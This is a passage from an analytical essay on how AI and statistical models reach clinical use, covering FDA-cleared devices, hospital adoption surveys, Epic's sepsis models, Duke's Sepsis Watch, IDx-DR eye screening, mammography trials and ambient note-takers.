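Being on the list is weak evidence that a device helps patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through 510(k) clearance, which usually requires no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results. Researchers had tested only three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

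The search may have missed trials that didn't name the device, and software that sharpens images has little need for a trial that measures deaths. But even if Lunde missed nine out of every ten trials of patient outcomes, about 30 devices, or 2%, would have had one. London's case for accepting black boxes depended on thorough testing, which nearly all of these devices have not had.

### From clearance to use

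Lee and Youn warn that authorisation does not mean adoption, and a cleared device may go unsold. Insurance claims give one measure of use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of 16.0 million privately insured American adults for AI services with their own billing codes. From 2018 to 2023, doctors billed for such services 14,133 times, for 8,272 people, or about 5 in every 10,000. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three quarters of the six-year total came from one kind of tool, which estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow.

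The best-known version of that tool, HeartFlow's, combines the two kinds of model. Neural networks trace the arteries on the scan, and fluid-flow equations then estimate the pressure at each point. A cardiologist who doubts the estimate can measure the pressure directly by threading a wire into the artery.

Hospitals' survey answers suggest far wider use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of 2,203 American hospitals surveyed in 2025 used some form of AI. Predictive AI, which estimates risks or labels, was used by 69%, and generative AI, which writes text, by 77%.

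| Use of AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from a recording of the visit | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% |
| Helping to read medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Summarising a chart for nursing handover | 33% |
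| Chatbot for patients | 32% |
| Requesting an insurer's approval in advance | 30% |
| Summarising a chart when a patient changes care setting | 26% |

Although 55% of hospitals use AI to help read images, hardly any patients have an AI service on their bill. Most imaging software has no billing code of its own, and hospitals pay for it by subscription or get it with a scanner. The survey also counts a hospital as a user if it has a single tool, and the person who answers is usually in charge of IT. Neither source shows how many patients' care an AI system affects.

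### Where white-box models still rule

Clinical guidelines still mostly use white-box models, such as CURB65. To estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, NICE recommends QRISK3, a successor to QRISK2, and the 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure uses PREVENT, a set of regression equations with published weights.

One of these equations, MELD, has ranked most adults on the American liver transplant waiting list since 2002. It combines a few blood tests with fixed weights. Women on the list were less likely than men to receive a liver and more likely to die waiting, partly because one of the tests measures creatinine. Creatinine comes from muscle, so women tend to have less of it than men with the same kidney damage, and the score underestimated how sick they were. The version in use since July 2023 adds 1.33 points for women. Records of deaths revealed the gap, but because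 the weights were public, anyone could see how creatinine contributed to it and how large the correction was.

Guideline committees may favour white-box models for reasons other than trust. A committee can print a score on a page, and any clinic can use it the same day for free. To recommend a neural network, the committee would have to recommend a particular version of a company's product. More complex models also rarely perform better on small tables of clinical data.

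Newer methods can produce scores of this kind too. In 2017 Aaron Struck and colleagues published 2HELPS2B, which estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure from features of a brain-wave recording. An optimisation program, an earlier relative of FasterRisk, set the points. The total runs from 0 to 7, and the name is a mnemonic for the items. Some hospitals use the score to decide how long to keep monitoring a patient.

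The models inside health-record software are harder to identify. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report that in 2024, 52.2% of hospitals had machine-learning models built into their records, and 54.8% had other predictive models, a category that includes ordinary regression. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, used the 2025 survey and counted a hospital as using a type of model only if it had that type both inside and outside the record. By that stricter count, 52.0% used machine learning, 45.9% used other predictive models and 61.1% used generative AI.

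The older statistical models are still common, but the survey's categories don't separate readable models from unreadable ones. A small decision tree counts as machine learning, and a regression with secret weights could count as an "other" model. Even experts label the same product differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls Epic's sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care, although its first version is a penalised regression.

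### Epic's sepsis model

Clinicians who used the first version of Epic's sepsis model saw only a score, updated every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. At the study's alert threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the figures that Patel and colleagues collected.

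Of every 1,000 stays in that test, 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it also flagged about 159 stays without sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from outside tests that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

If the weights had been published, a doctor might have questioned the use of antibiotics as an input, but finding the low AUC still required running the model on local patients.

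Hospitals were slow to give up the first version even after the bad results. Epic released the replacement in 2022, but Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 organisations still ran the first version in May 2025 and 78 ran the second.

The replacement is even less readable, but it works better. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. Under the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to build it, the AUC was 0.89. That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

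At a threshold of 9, Epic's new sepsis model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk, so a nurse could easily mistake a score of 60 for a 60% risk. Epic gives its customers access to details of how it developed the model, so a hospital's analysts may understand the score much better than the person who receives the alert.

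### Duke's Sepsis Watch

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started using its own sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department. Its developers had trained the model, a deep network, on about 42,000 hospital stays. Nobody could see how it reached its predictions, and the team didn't try to add explanations.

Instead, the staff helped design how the hospital would use the network. Specialist nurses watched a screen that showed each patient as a card, coloured by risk. When a card showed high risk, a nurse looked into the case and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided what to do. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the system in use, reported in 2020 that the nurses often read the patient's chart before calling, because they needed something to tell the doctor besides a colour. The network could not give reasons, so the nurses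 supplied their own, which explained why the patient might have sepsis but not why the network had flagged the case.

Mark Sendak and colleagues, who developed the system, described it in a 2020 paper whose title begins *The human body is a black box*. They argued for concentrating less on interpretability and more on defining the problem with the people who face it, building relationships with them, respecting their professional judgement and acting on their feedback. Their argument fits what happened at Duke, but they were describing their own project, and the hospital never tried a readable version alongside it. Sepsis Watch therefore shows that staff will work with an opaque model under good conditions, but not whether a readable one would have taken less effort to introduce.

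Outside testing of Sepsis Watch also came late. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group in Ohio, nearly seven years after Duke began using it.

### An eye test built on lesion detectors

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people with diabetes need regular checks because early damage has no symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that makes the diagnosis without a doctor. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and the software outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to come back in 12 months.

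IDx-DR, developed by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has separate detectors for the signs that an eye doctor looks for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further algorithm combines their outputs, so no single network goes straight from photograph to diagnosis. The design resembles a concept bottleneck, and it lets developers and regulators check each detector against what specialists see. But the detectors are still opaque, and the clinic staff who run the test get only the result.

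The system had better evidence behind it than most devices. In a trial at 10 primary care sites, it caught 87% of the people with more than mild disease and gave the right answer for 91% of those without it. In a later randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, all the young people with diabetes offered the AI test completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The company accepted legal responsibility for the system's diagnoses, and the test has had its own permanent billing code since 2021.

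The test has not spread widely, despite its advantages. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found only 15,097 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, though about 38 million Americans have diabetes. Clinics have to buy a camera, find room for it and train someone to take the photographs, which probably put many off. Competing systems use the same billing code, so the claims can't show whether clinics preferred the one built on lesion detectors.

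### Mammography

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over some of this reading. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or a process in which Transpara, a deep learning system, first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-scoring mammograms, the suspicious areas the software had marked, but not how it had produced the scores or marks.

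In a screening trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The trial's primary outcome, published in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and often mean that the earlier screening missed something. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial can't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of more than 18%.

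Twelve German screening sites began offering radiologists an AI reading system in July 2021, two years before the first MASAI results, and let them choose whether to use it for each woman. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on 463,094 women screened at these sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they did not. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but radiologists who were free to choose used an opaque system for more than half of the women.

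The trials didn't separate the score from the marks, so they can't show whether radiologists would have trusted the score alone. Radiologists can also easily disagree with a mark by looking at that spot on the scan and judging it themselves, which is impossible with a sepsis score of 60.

### Note-takers and language models

Language models have spread faster than any of these systems, even though they are among the least readable models. The most common kind in hospitals is the ambient note-taker, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. By 2025, 73% of hospitals used one (see table).

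Richwine and colleagues compare the 77% of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 with 32% a year earlier. The earlier figure covered only tools built into the health record, which 61% of hospitals used in 2025, so use of those tools still nearly doubled in a year. None of the generative AI hospitals use went through the FDA as a device, since according to Mesko no device on the agency's list uses generative AI.

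Individual doctors have adopted AI as quickly. AMA (2026) reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians the American Medical Association surveyed in early 2026 use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that 39% now have it summarise medical studies and care standards for them, three times the 13% in the survey before. Doctors who are keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

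Richwine and colleagues think that note-takers spread partly because hospitals see them as low-risk. Low stakes may have helped note-takers get past hospital committees, but they don't predict the rest of the table well. If they did, hospitals would use AI more for paperwork than for treatment, but 41% use it to recommend treatments and only 30% use it to request approval from insurers. Errors in notes can also be serious, since an invented drug allergy can do harm years later.

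Some of the figures fit better with the idea that hospitals adopt AI whose output is easy to check. 73% of hospitals use AI to write notes, which a doctor who has just seen the patient can check. Only 33% use it for nursing handover, where a nurse would have to read the chart to check the AI's summary. However, 70% use risk predictions for inpatients, which nobody can check at the time. Those tools are much older and often come with the health record. Clinicians also don't always check what they could, as with the physicians who accepted wrong answers because of a plausible citation.

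Convenience explains the most cases, because the popular tools take over a job that somebody was already doing and disliked. The time they save may be modest. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, published by Paul Lukac and colleagues in 2025, one note-taking tool cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and another made no clear difference. Doctors may value not having to type during a visit more than the time saved. Hospitals may also earn more, since a fuller note can justify a higher bill.

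### Payment, workflow and the other causes

Payment can spread even a tool that doesn't help. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, a predecessor of the systems in the Swedish and German studies. Medicare soon paid extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 625,625 mammograms read with or without the software and reported in 2015 that radiologists were no more accurate with it.

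Few newer tools have had that advantage. By late 2024, only two machine-learning tools had permanent billing codes, the eye test and the one that estimates blood flow in heart arteries, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. Several others had temporary codes, which record use without guaranteeing payment, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* calls financing the gatekeeper of clinical adoption. The heart tool fits that account, but the eye test stayed rare despite having a code, and hospitals bought note-takers that had none. Payment seems to matter most for tools that add a step to someone's day, though it isn't always enough even for those.

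In the hospital data, workflow is the best-supported explanation for which models enter care. Hospitals with Epic's health record were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than hospitals with other suppliers, after adjusting for size, finances and membership of a larger group. Hospitals that took AI tools from their record supplier had 2.5 more uses of AI on average than those that didn't. The supplier may not have caused the difference, because hospitals that choose Epic may be keener on technology in ways the survey didn't measure. But the pattern matches older cases. MYCIN could explain its reasoning but took half an hour of typing, and it failed. CURB65 changed admissions in American emergency departments once software filled it in.

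Evidence has had less influence than clinicians say it should. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians called proof of safety and effectiveness critical for wider adoption. Everson and colleagues found that about a third of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had not checked most of them for accuracy or bias on their own patients, or monitored most of them after installation. More than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic sepsis model four years after the Michigan test. Mammography is the main exception, perhaps because public screening programmes have to defend decisions they make for a whole population.

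Doctors ranked clear rules on liability highest among the regulatory changes that would make them trust AI more, but there is little evidence that liability has held adoption back. The one company in these cases that took on the legal risk sold a product that few clinics used, and hospitals installed AI note-takers while it was still unclear who was liable for a wrong note. Liability may matter more for the very few systems that act without a doctor.

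Readability appears to have mattered in guidelines and transplant rules, where many people must agree on a formula and the public can ask to see it. It is hard to find a hospital purchase that depended on it. Epic's customers accepted a regression they could not see, then began replacing it with a tree-based model they could not have followed even if they had seen it. Duke's nurses worked with a deep network, and German radiologists chose to use one more often than not.

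Readability may still affect adoption, because hospitals have seldom had a real choice. No published study seems to have offered clinicians or hospitals a readable and an opaque version of the same tool and compared how much they used each. Epic's change of model comes closest, but both versions were secret, and the second was also more accurate. A hospital could run the experiment fairly cheaply by fitting a GA2M and a boosted-tree model to the same records, where the two are likely to be about equally accurate, and putting each behind the same alert on half its wards. After a year it could count how often staff opened the alert, acted on it or asked to switch it off. Staff on the GA2M wards would need access to the model's curves, or the two versions would look identical to them.
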